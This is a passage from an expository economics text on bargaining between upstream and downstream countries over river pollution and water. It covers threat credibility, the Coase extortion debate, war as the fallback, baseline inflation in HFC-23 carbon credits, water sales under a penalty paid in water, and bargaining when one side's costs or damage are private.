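The downstream country may also be able to give up both its industry and the river. Suppose this would leave it with a payoff of zero. Once the threatened discharge passes 0.472, the downstream country would rather leave than suffer the damage, so any larger threat hurts only the upstream country. The upstream country's best threat is then 0.472, and the payment is about 0.21. A town that can switch to another water source is in a similar position.

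### Whether the polluter would carry it out

If the downstream country refuses to pay, a polluter that discharges 1 gets 0, but it would get 0.473 by returning to its usual level. A neighbour who expects the polluter to do what is best for itself at that point will ignore the threat. Kohlberg and Neyman point out that a purely competitive analysis dismisses such a threat as incredible, and that under that analysis the option of walking out in their example would change nothing. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), a lecture from 1959, explains that carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, so the threatener has to make it plausible.

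In Nash's first stage, each party can bind itself to its threat, so this problem does not arise. Some threats are believable even with little commitment, though. Threatening to discharge 0.5 would raise the payment from 0.17 to 0.23. Carrying out the threat would cost the upstream country only about 0.015 and its neighbour about 0.127, so an irritated government could well do it.

Reputation may also take the place of formal commitment. *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) studies two parties who keep acting while they bargain, as countries do before they sign a pollution treaty. Each party has a small chance of being stubborn, which means it will stick to a fixed demand and a fixed way of behaving. A rational party can gain by imitating a stubborn one. It does best to demand the share that Nash's threat theory gives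 it, refuse anything less, and carry out the threat in every period until the other side gives in. As the chance of real stubbornness shrinks to zero, this secures almost all of that share.

So the threat can work without a binding promise to carry it out. But the parties in this model can sign an enforceable contract at the end, and Abreu and Pearce found that many divisions remain possible without one. The upstream country would also have to discharge 1 while it waited, and bear the cost. The result fits two governments that have dealt with each other for decades better than it fits a factory facing a town.

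### The dispute over extortion

Some of Coase's critics objected that people could threaten to start harmful activities just to be paid not to. *The World(s) in the Model(s)* (Medema, 2014) traces this objection to Stanislaw Wellisz, who suggested the possibility in 1964. Mumey re-examined the Coase theorem in 1971, and Daly and Giertz's *Externalities, Extortion, and Efficiency* (1975) prompted a further exchange of comments and replies in 1978.

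Defenders of Coase can reply that extortion changes the payment but not the discharges. In the example, the two countries agree on the efficient discharges whatever the upstream country threatens. On this view, the objection to extortion is about fairness, and someone who dislikes the result should change who holds the right.

The reply covers only the moment when the countries strike a deal. If the upstream country has no spare capacity, it would spend up to 0.25 to build some, because the threat adds that much to its payoff. That is up to a third of the joint payoff spent on equipment it hopes never to use. A defender can answer that the downstream country should pay it not to build, in an earlier Coasean bargain. That works if the downstream country sees the plan coming and knows who might carry it out, but much less well if anyone can become a potential polluter.

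The threat also leaves the parties worse off overall if talks fail. A deal would be efficient, but without one their combined payoff is 0.565 after ordinary pollution and −0.88 if the upstream country has bound itself to discharge 1.

David Bramhall and Edwin Mills raised a related problem in 1966. Paying polluters to cut back makes polluting industries more profitable, so new firms enter, and output and pollution rise in the long run. Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar who had made the same point in 1965, changed his mind in 1968 and argued that the negotiations that solve the short-run problem would also solve this one. His argument again assumes that the victims can bargain with every firm that might enter. That assumption is more plausible on a river shared by two countries, since the upstream government can agree to keep new polluters out.

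Neither side clearly won the debate over whether extortion refutes the theorem. Medema (2014), in *‘A magnificent business prospect . . .’*, found that authors' answers depended on the assumptions in their models. Some experimental evidence suggests that bargaining can still work without clear rights. Bar-Gill and Engel (2016), in *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights*, found that property rights had only a limited effect on efficiency.

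### When the alternative is war

A downstream country cannot use its own waste as a threat, but it may be able to threaten military force. *Peaceful Agreements to Share a River* (van den Brink and Nevrekar, 2020) models neighbouring countries that can fight over water instead of sharing it. Each country's chance of winning depends on its military investment, and the winner takes all the water available at the upstream country. If they agree to share, the countries divide the water without any payments.

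Suppose the upstream country has one unit of water, the downstream country has none of its own, and a country that uses x units gains √x. If each has an even chance of winning a war for all the water, war is worth 0.5 to both. Each country will accept any share of at least a quarter, since √0.25 = 0.5, so both prefer a split that leaves the upstream country between 25% and 75% of the water to fighting. If the downstream country has an 80% chance of winning, the upstream share must lie between 4% and 36%.

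Van den Brink and Nevrekar prove that some peaceful split always exists, however strong each side is, if benefits are nonnegative, increasing and concave (each extra unit of water is worth no more than the one before). The winner of a war takes all the water, and with such benefits, getting the average amount that war would yield for certain is at least as good as fighting. War destroys nothing in their model, so if benefits were proportional to water, only one split would be peaceful. The result also assumes that both sides agree on the odds of winning. If each thought it had an 80% chance, each would demand at least 64% of the water.

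The same reasoning applies to pollution if the two countries can fight over who holds the right. If each is equally likely to win, the upstream country expects half of 0.473, or 0.236, from war, and the downstream country expects the average of 0.092 and 0.473, or 0.282. The Nash solution then has the upstream country cut its discharge and also pay about 0.04. If its neighbour had no army, it would instead receive 0.17, so the threat of war changes the payment substantially even without any fighting. If war would reduce both countries' payoffs by the same amount, the payment stays the same, although there is more to gain from peace.

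A payment made to prevent a war may also have to be repeated. In *A Theory of Brinkmanship Conflicts and Commitments*, Schwarz and Sonin studied an aggressor who cannot promise to stay peaceful after being paid. They found that a steady stream of payments works better than a lump sum, because the aggressor always has future payments to lose.

### Polluters who raise their own baseline

If a polluter's threat to discharge more works, the polluter doesn't have to carry it out. But if the payment depends on how much the polluter cuts from its past discharge, it has a reason to pollute more before the payments start.

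Suppose the downstream country offers 0.918 for each unit cut below last year's discharge, the rate that makes the efficient cut worthwhile. A polluter that discharged 0.397 last year would cut to 0.162 and receive 0.22. If it had known about the scheme in advance, it would have raised last year's discharge to about 0.75 and received 0.54. The extra pollution would have cost it 0.17 but raised its payment by 0.32, and the river would have been dirtier for that year.

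Something like this happened with HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Carbon-credit schemes under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, counted each tonne of it as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A plant that produced 3 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of refrigerant could therefore earn 351 credits per tonne of refrigerant by burning the gas, twice as many as a plant that produced half as much waste. In *Is the global carbon market working?*, a 2007 article in *Nature*, Michael Wara calculated that producers in developing countries could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant. He estimated that destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million, while the credits would be worth up to €4.7 billion.

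As safeguards, the scheme for developing countries admitted only plants with an operating record from before 2005 and capped the waste it would credit at 3% of output. In 2011, Lambert Schneider compared the plants' own monitoring data from different periods and found that the plants generated significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it.

*Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* (Schneider and Anja Kollmuss, 2015) examined a related scheme, under which Russian plants earned credits for destroying HFC-23 or SF6, another potent greenhouse gas. Every project increased its waste gas to unprecedented levels once it could earn credits for the increase. Rising demand for the plants' products could explain some of the extra waste, but it does not easily explain why the increase came when the crediting rules allowed it.

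The evidence from these plants shows that polluters will create pollution in order to be paid for removing it, which the reply about efficient deals overlooks. It does not show that polluters make threats, because the plants were responding to a published rate and not bargaining with a victim. Vittel avoided the problem by paying farmers to farm in a certain way, not for the amount of nitrate removed, so a farmer who had spread more fertiliser the year before would not have earned more.

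## An upstream country that sells water and owes a penalty for pollution

An upstream country often controls both the amount and the quality of the water that reaches its neighbour, and one treaty can cover both. Under such a treaty, the downstream country pays for water and the upstream country owes a penalty for its pollution. Whether they can agree depends on how much water each has and on how much harm the pollution does.

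### Trading clean water

Suppose first that there is no pollution, that 9 units of water rise in the upstream country and 3 in the downstream one, and that one more unit is worth 10 minus the amount a country already uses. Before they trade, one more unit is worth 1 upstream and 7 downstream, so the two can trade at any price between 1 and 7. At a price of 4, the upstream country wants to sell three units and the downstream country wants to buy three. Each then uses 6 units, and the joint payoff rises by 9, with each country gaining 4.5.

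In *Trading water along a river*, Wang (2011) studied a river with any number of countries, where each can sell water only to the next one down. These sales produce the allocation with the highest total benefit, and no group of countries could do better by trading only among themselves. Wang also found that the countries above any point on the river get more than under the downstream incremental distribution and less than under its mirror image, the upstream incremental distribution. With two countries, the downstream rule gives the upstream country none of the gain and the upstream rule gives it all of it, so the 4.5 lies between them.

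A market like this works only if every country accepts who owns the water. *River Sharing and Water Trade* (Ansink, Gengenbach and Weikard, 2012) found that with four or more countries, the benefits of trade may be too small to persuade all of them to accept this ownership. Some then trade, while others may take water as it flows past.

### A penalty paid in water

Wang's model leaves out pollution. Patel and Ramachandran (2019) added it for two countries in *A Bilateral River Bargaining Problem with Negative Externality*. They assume territorial sovereignty, under which each country owns the water that rises on its own land, but they attach a duty to that right. Since no authority can tax a country for the harm it does across a border, they propose a treaty that requires the upstream country to let c units of water flow down free of charge for every unit it consumes. They call this "negative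 water".

Water makes sense as compensation because a larger flow dilutes the waste. In Patel and Ramachandran's description, the downstream country's cost of getting usable water falls as the flow increases, until the flow is large enough to cause floods. Their working model uses constant rates instead of this curve.

The upstream country has e₁ units of water and consumes x₁. It releases cx₁ for free and can sell the rest, e₁ − (1 + c)x₁, at a price of α per unit. The downstream country has e₂ units of its own and consumes x₂. The other parameters are:

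- a₁ and a₂, the value of the first unit of water to each country
- b₁ and b₂, the rate at which that value falls, so that the next unit is worth a₁ − b₁x₁ upstream and a₂ − b₂x₂ downstream
- β₁, the treatment cost that the upstream country saves per unit of penalty water because it does not clean up
- β₂, the treatment cost that the downstream country bears per unit of penalty water

(The a's and b's have nothing to do with the disagreement payoffs that carried those letters earlier.) The payoffs are:

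- upstream: a₁x₁ − (b₁/2)x₁² + β₁cx₁ + α(e₁ − (1 + c)x₁)
- downstream: a₂x₂ − (b₂/2)x₂² − β₂cx₁ − α(x₂ − e₂ − cx₁)

If the countries don't agree on a sale, the upstream country uses as much water as the penalty allows. Its consumption and the water it owes must add up to e₁, so x₁ + cx₁ = e₁ and it consumes e₁/(1 + c). The downstream country has its own water plus the penalty water, or e₂ + ce₁/(1 + c).

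### The seller's lowest price and the buyer's highest

Suppose the upstream country now gives up one small unit of its own consumption. It no longer owes the c units that went with it, so it has 1 + c more units to sell and earns α(1 + c). It loses the value of the water, a₁ − b₁x₁, and the treatment saving β₁c. Starting from its no-sale consumption, it gains from selling only if the price is at least:

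[a₁ + β₁c − b₁e₁/(1 + c)] / (1 + c)

The downstream country pays for 1 + c units but has only one more to use, because the other c would have arrived free. It gains the value of that unit, a₂ − b₂x₂, and saves β₂c in treatment. It therefore gains from buying only if the price is at most:

[a₂ + β₂c − b₂(e₂ + ce₁/(1 + c))] / (1 + c)

Both prices have the same divisor, so it drops out when they are compared. The countries can agree on a sale if:

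a₁ + β₁c − b₁e₁/(1 + c) ≤ a₂ + β₂c − b₂(e₂ + ce₁/(1 + c))

The left side is what the upstream country loses by using one unit less, including the cost of the extra clean-up it would have to do. The right side is what the downstream country gains by using one unit more, including what it saves on treatment. A sale is possible when the water is worth more downstream.

The same condition determines whether an agreement can produce a gain. Payments cancel out of the joint payoff because the downstream country buys what the upstream country sells. Let D be the right side of the condition minus the left side. Moving q units of consumption downstream changes the joint payoff by Dq − (b₁ + b₂)q²/2. If D is zero or negative, moving any water lowers the joint payoff. If D is positive, the best amount to move is D/(b₁ + b₂), and the gain is D²/(2(b₁ + b₂)). When D is zero, the seller's lowest price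 equals the buyer's highest, but trading at that price produces no gain.

### An example with 12 units upstream and 2 downstream

Suppose both countries have a = 10 and b = 1, with e₁ = 12 and e₂ = 2. The upstream country owes c = 0.25 units of penalty water for each unit it consumes. For each unit of penalty water, it saves β₁ = 0.5 in treatment costs and the downstream country bears a cost of β₂ = 2.

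Without a sale, the upstream country consumes 12/1.25 = 9.6 units and releases 2.4, which gives the downstream country 4.4. Consuming one unit less would cost the upstream country 10 + 0.125 − 9.6 = 0.525. Consuming one unit more would be worth 10 + 0.5 − 4.4 = 6.1 to the downstream country. Dividing both values by 1.25 gives a price range from 0.42 to 4.88. A downstream government that overlooked the free water it would lose might pay up to 5.6, and at that price it would be worse off.

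D is 5.575, so the best plan moves about 2.79 units of consumption downstream. The market-clearing price, at which the seller wants to sell exactly as much as the buyer wants to buy, is 2.65.

| | No sale | Sale at 2.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream consumption | 9.6 | 6.8 |
| Penalty water released free | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Water sold | 0 | 3.5 |
| Downstream consumption | 4.4 | 7.2 |
| Upstream payoff | 51.1 | 55.0 |
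| Downstream payoff | 29.5 | 33.4 |

The joint payoff rises from 80.6 to 88.4, a gain of about 7.8. Each country gets half, as it would under the Nash bargaining solution, but only because b₁ and b₂ are equal. In general, the market-clearing price gives the upstream country the share b₁/(b₁ + b₂) of the gain, so the country whose value for water changes faster gets more. Abraham argues in *Transboundary externalities and the river sharing problem*, which uses a related two-country model, that this asymmetry may make the market price unattractive, and uses the Nash solution to find a price that splits the gain more equally.

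Unlike the lump sum for clean water, the price of water can change the joint gain. If the countries agree only on a price and the upstream country decides how much to sell, a price of 1 leads it to sell about 0.9 units, and the joint gain is only 3.5. To get the full gain of 7.8, the contract must also fix the quantity at 3.5 units, unless the price would lead the upstream country to sell that much anyway. With the quantity fixed, the average price can be anywhere from about 1.5 to 3.8. This range is narrower than the 0.42 to 4.88 for the first small amount sold, because later units cost the seller more and are worth less to the buyer.

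*River Sharing* (Gudmundsson, Hougaard and Ko, 2018) models a river without pollution. The countries first choose how much water to consume, in order from the source downstream. They then bargain over payments with randomly chosen proposers, as in Okada's model, and each country's share of any gain again equals its chance of making the proposal.

Their planner sets those chances, and can see where the water rises but not what it is worth to anyone. For the outcome always to be efficient, a country's chance may depend only on what the countries above it consume. With two countries, the chances must not depend on consumption at all. If the upstream country could raise its share from 50% to 70% by choosing a consumption that cut the gain from 7.8 to 6, it would do so, because it would get 4.2 instead of 3.9. One of their rules sets the chances in proportion to the water that rises in each country.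 In the example, this would give the upstream country 12/14 of the gain, or 6.7.

### How the endowments decide

If the downstream country has more water of its own, it values an additional unit less, so the highest price it will pay falls. With the other figures unchanged, that price equals the lowest price the upstream country will accept when e₂ is about 7.6, and there is no sale at higher values of e₂. The table gives the results for several endowments.

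| Upstream water | Downstream water | Seller's lowest price | Buyer's highest price | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 0.42 | 4.88 | 7.8 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.42 | 2.48 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.42 | 0.08 | No sale |
| 6 | 1 | 4.26 | 6.64 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6.82 | 6.48 | No sale |

In the third row, the downstream country already has more water than it can use, and would pay a little for more only to avoid some treatment. In the last row, both countries badly want water. In both rows, moving water downstream would lower the joint payoff, so the lack of a sale is not a failure to agree.

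The fourth row is the first to assume a drought that halves the water in both countries. A sale is still worthwhile, but the whole price range has moved up, and the market-clearing price has doubled to 5.45. If the countries had signed a contract at 2.65 in a normal year, the upstream country would now lose on every unit it sold. Patel and Ramachandran observe that disputes over shared rivers return during droughts despite agreements and court awards. One of their examples is the Cauvery, which the Indian states of Karnataka and Tamil Nadu share. Their model suggests that an agreement would last longer if the price varied with the flow.

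Extra water upstream makes a sale more attractive only if it lowers the value of water faster upstream than downstream. The upstream country keeps a share 1/(1 + c) of each extra unit and releases the rest free, so this condition holds only when c is less than b₁/b₂. In the example, b₁/b₂ is 1 and c is 0.25, so extra water helps. If the penalty c were more than 1, each extra unit would make a sale less attractive.

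### What a larger penalty does to the sale

Under the penalty, the downstream country receives water without paying for it. The more it receives this way, the less it will buy and the less the upstream country has left to sell.

| Penalty c | Consumption without a sale (upstream, downstream) | Price range | Water sold | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.6 and 4.4 | 0.42 to 4.88 | 3.5 | 7.8 |
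| 0.5 | 8.0 and 6.0 | 1.50 to 3.33 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.75 | 6.9 and 7.1 | 2.01 to 2.49 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 6.0 and 8.0 | None | None | None |

Sales stop once the penalty reaches about 0.9. (They become possible again above about 7.4, where the treatment costs are so high that the upstream country should hardly use any water.)

The parameter c sets both the penalty and the treatment costs. Isolating the penalty's effect requires holding the treatment saving at 0.125 and the treatment cost at 0.5 for each unit that the upstream country consumes, as in the original example, and changing only the amount of water it owes. With a penalty of 0.76, the upstream country consumes 6.8 units without any sale, the same as it did after selling water at 2.65. The joint payoff is already at its maximum of 88.4, so no agreement can make both countries better off. The upstream country gets 45.8 instead of 55.0.

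With a penalty of 1, the upstream country releases too much water. It consumes 6 units and its neighbour 8. One more unit would be worth 4.125 to the upstream country, while the downstream country would lose 2.5 by giving it up. Both would gain if the upstream country paid an amount between those figures to release a little less, as a polluter may pay for permission to pollute when its neighbour has a right to clean water. Patel and Ramachandran's model excludes this deal because it assumes that the downstream country always pays and the water always moves downstream. Their test can therefore fail either because the water is already where it is worth most or because the penalty has pushed too much of it downstream, in which case the countries need a different contract.

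Patel and Ramachandran say that a treaty could establish the penalty, but an upstream country with no treaty owes nothing. In the example, it would use about 10.1 units, let the remaining 1.9 flow downstream, and sell some of its share. At the market-clearing price it would end up with 56.7, compared with 55.0 under the penalty, and the downstream country would be worse off by the same 1.7. A sale is possible with or without a penalty, but the upstream country has no reason to accept one unless it gets something else in return or someone can enforce it.

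*The geometric adjudication of water rights in international rivers* (2026) takes a similar approach. Rules first assign water rights using only objective information about the countries, which then trade those rights in a market. Under one of the rules, upstream countries, particularly Uganda and South Sudan, keep rather small portions of their inflows. Such a rule affects how much trading remains, just as a large penalty does.

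### Whether selling water makes the river cleaner

Patel and Ramachandran assume that each unit of water the upstream country consumes causes a fixed amount of pollution, so the country can pollute less only by consuming less. Suppose instead that it can clean up part of its waste, and that the treaty lowers the penalty accordingly.

In this example, the penalty gives the upstream country a reason to clean up only if it can sell water. Without a sale, cleaning up enough to lower c from 0.25 to 0.20 reduces its payoff from 51.1 to 51.0. The country has so much water that the last unit is worth only 0.4 to it, while each unit it gives up as a penalty saves it 0.5 in treatment, so it does better by giving up water than by cleaning up. With a sale, it could have sold each of those units for 2.65, and the same clean-up raises its payoff from 55.0 to 56.0.

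That result depends on the particular values. Abraham finds that the market price cannot guarantee that the upstream country will reduce pollution, and that the more equal price from the Nash solution may not lead it to do so either. Abraham therefore proposes a "Nash Abatement Price" that gives the upstream country an incentive to clean up, and shows that if no such price exists, no other pricing policy can provide that incentive.

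Abraham also finds that pollution reduces the amount of water the countries trade. In Patel and Ramachandran's model, a higher treatment cost downstream has the opposite effect if the penalty stays the same. It raises the most the buyer would pay, because each purchase reduces upstream consumption and the waste that comes with it. Their formula assumes that the water the downstream country buys needs no treatment, which seems optimistic for a polluted river. If each unit also cost 2 to treat, the most the buyer would pay in the example would fall from 4.88 to 2.88, and the joint gain would fall from 7.8 to 2.4.

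### Mistakes in the published model

The price limits above come from Patel and Ramachandran's own equations, but several of the claims they base on them are wrong.

They say that the upstream country will take part only if (a₁ + β₁c)/b₁ is at least e₁/(1 + c), and the downstream country only if (a₂ + β₂c)/b₂ is at least e₂ + ce₁/(1 + c). These conditions mean only that each country would still like more water at its no-sale share, so they do not ensure a deal. When both countries have 2 units, as in the last row of the table of endowments, both conditions hold easily, but the seller wants at least 6.82 and the buyer will pay at most 6.48.

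The condition on the upstream country is not even necessary. If it fails, the upstream country has more water than it wants and will gladly sell some at any price above zero. Suppose it has 16 units instead of 12. Its best choice without a sale is to use about 10.1 and release 2.5 as the penalty, which leaves 3.3 that it has no use for. What matters is where those 3.3 units go when nobody pays for them:

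- If a dam can hold them back, the downstream country has to buy them, and the gain from agreement is 14.4.
- If they run down the river anyway, the downstream country gets them for nothing, and the gain from agreement is 1.7.

The failed condition therefore matters only if the unwanted water would flow down anyway, and even then it changes the starting point without ruling out a deal. An upstream country with a dam has a reason to store water solely to sell it, because doing so makes its neighbour willing to pay more. Abraham calls this "strategic storage". It lowers both the downstream country's payoff and the joint payoff. The upstream country loses little by holding back water it does not need, so a threat to do so is easier to believe than a threat to discharge more waste than suits it.

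The formula for the agreed price is also wrong. The price has to make the two countries' consumption add up to the water available, e₁ + e₂. Solving for it gives:

α = [(b₂(a₁ + β₁c) + b₁(a₂ + β₂c) − b₁b₂(e₁ + e₂)) / (b₁ + b₂)] / (1 + c)

This contains a weighted average of a₁ and a₂, but Patel and Ramachandran's formula adds a₁ to a₂ and β₁ to β₂. In the example, their formula gives a price of 10.9 instead of the correct 2.65, although the buyer would not pay more than 8.4 even for its first unit of water.

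They also say that the countries will agree if and only if the agreed price lies between the seller's lowest price and the buyer's highest. That is true of the correct price, but the test doesn't need the price, which is a weighted average of the two limits and so always lies between them. The countries will agree if and only if the seller's limit is below the buyer's.

Finally, their numerical illustration has no agreements in it. They set a₁ = 4, b₁ = 0.02, a₂ = 2, b₂ = 0.04, β₁ = 0.02, β₂ = 0.2 and c = 4, and report that the two countries can agree when the upstream country has 20 to 30 times as much water as the downstream one. With those parameters, the limits are:

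- seller's lowest price: 0.816 − 0.0008e₁
- buyer's highest price: 0.56 − 0.0064e₁ − 0.008e₂

When neither country has any water, the least the seller would accept is more than the most the buyer would pay. Extra water in either country widens this gap, so with these numbers the countries cannot agree on a sale at any endowment.

The reason is the size of the penalty. An upstream country that owes 4 units for each one it consumes keeps a fifth of its water and sends the rest downstream for free, although its first unit is worth twice as much as its neighbour's. If the 4 is a misprint for 0.04, or 4%, most of the illustration still works. With 30 times as much water upstream, a sale would then be possible once the downstream country had more than about 4 units of its own. The misprint is a guess, as the paper gives no other value for c.

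Patel and Ramachandran (2022) published the model in a journal as *A bargaining model for sharing water in a river with negative externality*, and again concluded that it has a unique solution that makes both countries better off. In the 2019 model, this holds only where the highest price the buyer would pay is above the lowest the seller would accept.

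## Bargaining when costs or damage are private knowledge

In the water-sale example, each country knew what a unit of water was worth to the other. A polluter, however, usually knows more than its neighbour about the cost of cleaning up, and it gains by exaggerating that cost. Klibanoff and Morduch (1995), in *Decentralization, Externalities, and Efficiency*, showed that this private knowledge can prevent a deal even when both sides know that the clean-up is worthwhile.

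In their example, the power company Ohio Electric could replace an old plant with a cleaner one, which would reduce the acid rain that falls on New York. New York would gain w, a figure both sides know. The company's own net benefit from the new plant is v, which may be positive or negative, and only the company knows it. The company has the right to decide whether to build, so New York can only offer it a payment x for building. The company accepts if v is at least −x, meaning its net cost of building is no more than the payment.

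Two things make such an offer less attractive to New York than it would be if v were public:

- New York overpays. If building would cost the company 0.2 and New York offers 0.5, the company keeps the extra 0.3.
- New York may pay for something that would have happened anyway. If v is positive, the company would have built the plant unpaid, and the payment buys nothing.

Let F(v) be the probability that the company's net benefit is below v. With an offer of x, the company builds with probability 1 − F(−x), so the offer costs New York x[1 − F(−x)] on average. Without an offer, the company builds with probability 1 − F(0). The offer therefore raises the chance of a new plant by F(0) − F(−x), and it is worth making only if:

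w[F(0) − F(−x)] ≥ x[1 − F(−x)]

Suppose v is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Then F(0) is 1/2 and F(−x) is (1 − x)/2, and the condition simplifies to w ≥ 1 + x.

If w is 1, no positive offer meets this condition. An offer of 0.2, for instance, would raise the chance of a new plant from 50% to 60%, which is worth 0.1 to New York, but New York would pay 0.2 in 60% of cases, or 0.12 on average. Yet the plant is worth building whatever the company's figure is, since even in the worst case it costs the company 1 and brings New York 1. Both sides know this, but the company still doesn't build half the time, and the average loss is a quarter of the highest joint payoff.

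### Why a small harm is harder to settle

When w is above 1, New York can offer up to w − 1 without losing on average. At w = 2 it can offer 1, which is enough to persuade the company in every case. New York then pays 1 for certain, and its chance of getting something worth 2 rises by 50 percentage points, so on average it just breaks even.

New York would rather gain than break even, though. If it can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it chooses x to maximise its expected gain, x(w − 1 − x)/2, so its best offer is (w − 1)/2. This offer reaches 1 only when w is 3.

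| New York's gain w | Chance that the plant is worth building | Chance of building if New York offers as much as it can without expecting a loss | Chance of building if New York makes the offer that suits it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 75% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without bargaining, the loss always grows with the externality, but with bargaining it grows only until w reaches 1, then shrinks, and disappears at 2. Klibanoff and Morduch suggest that this may help explain why people so rarely negotiate over externalities. "Small" here means small compared with the sums the polluter might gain or lose, so a small harm can still be large in absolute terms.

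The thresholds depend on how likely the polluter is to act unpaid. If v is equally likely to be anywhere from −a to b, some offer is worthwhile once w exceeds b, and full agreement is possible once w reaches a + b. A polluter that might gain a lot from cleaning up by itself is therefore a difficult partner, because its neighbour has a good reason to wait and see. (With a bell-shaped distribution that has no upper or lower limit, full agreement is never quite possible, although the loss does shrink towards zero as w grows.)

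Economists usually recommend a subsidy equal to the full external benefit. A government with the power to tax New York could impose one and get the efficient result. New York would not do so voluntarily, because it would pay w every time the company built, even though the company would sometimes have built without the subsidy.

The conclusion that no offer is worthwhile also depends on the plant being a yes-or-no decision. Klibanoff and Morduch point out that if the company could choose how much to clean, a subsidy would persuade even a company that would clean some anyway to clean more.

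### When the secret alone does no damage

The parties can sometimes reach an efficient agreement even when only the polluter knows the clean-up cost, if nobody expects the polluter to clean up unpaid. Suppose the downstream party in the first example loses 100 from dirty water, and the clean-up cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 120. If the upstream party makes the final offer, it asks for 100 whenever its cost is below that. The downstream party loses nothing by accepting, so the river is cleaned whenever cleaning is worthwhile.

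If the downstream party makes the final offer, it has to guess the polluter's cost. An offer of x gains it 100 − x with probability x/120, so its best offer is 50. A polluter with a cost of 70 refuses that offer, and the parties miss a joint gain of 30. When both figures were public, the right to make the last offer affected only the price, but now it also affects whether the parties reach a deal.

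If only the downstream user knows the damage and both parties know the cleaning cost, the downstream user should make the offer. If cleaning costs 70, the user offers 70 when its damage is higher and nothing when its damage is lower, and both outcomes are efficient.

Letting the informed side make the offer does not solve Ohio Electric's case. Klibanoff and Morduch prove that when w is below 2, no voluntary arrangement gives the efficient result without outside money, whoever proposes it. The problem is that New York doesn't know whether the company would build anyway, so the company would do better if it could remove this doubt. Eric Maskin suggested to them that the company could sign a contract with the government that forbids building unless New York pays w. New York would then pay w, and the company would build whenever building was worthwhile.

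This resembles the polluter's threat to discharge more and has the same weakness. A company that stands to gain from the new plant would want to build it even if New York refused to pay, and the government would want to allow it. Klibanoff and Morduch set such contracts aside because they think the company and the government would be tempted to agree secretly on an escape clause.

### A polluter that hides how much it cares

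The upstream country may also be the only one that knows how much it minds pollution. Kerschbamer and Maderner (2001), in *Optimal Control of Upstream Pollution under Asymmetric Information*, studied this case in a river model much like van der Laan and Moes's. In their model, the downstream country makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer without this information.

Kerschbamer and Maderner assume that the downstream country can measure the pollution in the river but not the upstream country's own discharge. A country that cares more pollutes less, but the downstream country can't reliably infer how much the upstream country cares from the state of the river, because some of the pollution comes from elsewhere, such as old contaminated sites. Dirty water might mean that the upstream country doesn't care, or that it cares a great deal but has inherited pollution from the past.

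In the square-root example, suppose the river in the upstream country carries 0.397 units of pollution. If the upstream country's damage function is q², as before, it discharges all of this itself. If its damage function is 2q², it discharges only 0.099, and the remaining 0.298 comes from elsewhere. The downstream country asks for a cut of 0.05.

- The less concerned country loses 0.041 in output and gains 0.037 from cleaner water, so it needs about 0.004 in compensation.
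- The more concerned country has already made the cheap cuts. It loses 0.093 in output and gains 0.074 from cleaner water, so it needs about 0.019.

A polluter that doesn't care much can therefore get almost five times as much by claiming that it does. A polluter also has a reason to understate its concern, because a country that cares less is better off without a deal than one that cares more, and could use that to demand more. Kerschbamer and Maderner prove that the temptation to exaggerate concern is always stronger in their model.

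The downstream country does best by offering a choice of contracts. The contract meant for the least concerned polluter requires the efficient cut. Those meant for more concerned polluters require a smaller cut for a lower payment, so that a less concerned polluter has little to gain by choosing one. The most concerned polluters may get no acceptable offer. An agreement with the least concerned polluter is still always possible, which fits Klibanoff and Morduch's remark about decisions that are not all-or-nothing.

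An earlier study by Huber and Wirl (1996), *Optimal incentives to reduce transboundary emissions*, reached the opposite conclusion. They designed payments from Austria to the former Czechoslovakia for cutting sulphur emissions. As Kerschbamer and Maderner describe the scheme, the payment rises with the polluter's concern for the environment, and a polluter that cares too little gets nothing. In Huber and Wirl's model, the polluter is tempted to claim that it doesn't care.

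The two studies differ in where the talks begin. Czechoslovakia's emissions came from decades of central planning, so they did not reflect what the new government wanted. Suppose that all 0.397 units in the river are the upstream country's own discharge, at a level inherited from planners regardless of how much the present government cares about pollution. A cut of 0.05 then costs either kind of government 0.041 in output. The less concerned government still needs a payment of 0.004 to agree. The more concerned one gains 0.074 from cleaner water, so it would benefit from the cut without any payment and has an incentive to hide this.

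Before making an offer, a victim needs to know whether the polluter chose its present level of pollution or inherited it. The answer can change over time, so a scheme designed for a country that has just left a planned economy would give the wrong incentives once its government had settled on its own standards. Measuring the discharge at the pipe shows how much the polluter cares about pollution only if the polluter chose that level.

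Hidden concern can also prevent a deal altogether if the contracts are less flexible. In Matsueda (2004), *Potential Failure of an International Environmental Agreement under Asymmetric Information*, the polluter first announces how much it would clean up without a deal. This announcement determines the cut, and the victim then offers a payment. A polluter that cares a lot sometimes bluffs by announcing the lower figure that an unconcerned polluter would give. Because the victim suspects this, it sometimes offers an amount that would satisfy only a bluffer. A polluter that doesn't care refuses that offer, even though both sides could have gained from an agreement.

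In this model, talks break down only if the victim initially thinks the polluter probably cares. In that case, they fail less often when the victim has more at stake. If each unit of pollution does the victim twice as much damage as the difference between the two kinds of polluter, 38% of the announcements of low concern end without a deal. If it does ten times as much, 16% do.

### When both sides have a secret

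Mäler (1990), in *International Environmental Problems*, considered information the main problem between an upstream and a downstream country. In his model, only the upstream country knows its clean-up cost and only the downstream country knows its damage, yet the bargaining is efficient. According to Kerschbamer and Maderner, this result depends on the two countries having equal bargaining power, which gives each such a large share of the gain that it has no reason to risk the deal by lying. They add that whether the shares are large enough depends on the details of the model.

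Equal power is not a general cure, because Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved an impossibility result that covers every way of bargaining. They wrote about a seller and a buyer of a single object. On a river, the object is the clean-up, the upstream party is the seller with a cost c, and the downstream party is the buyer with a damage d. They assume that:

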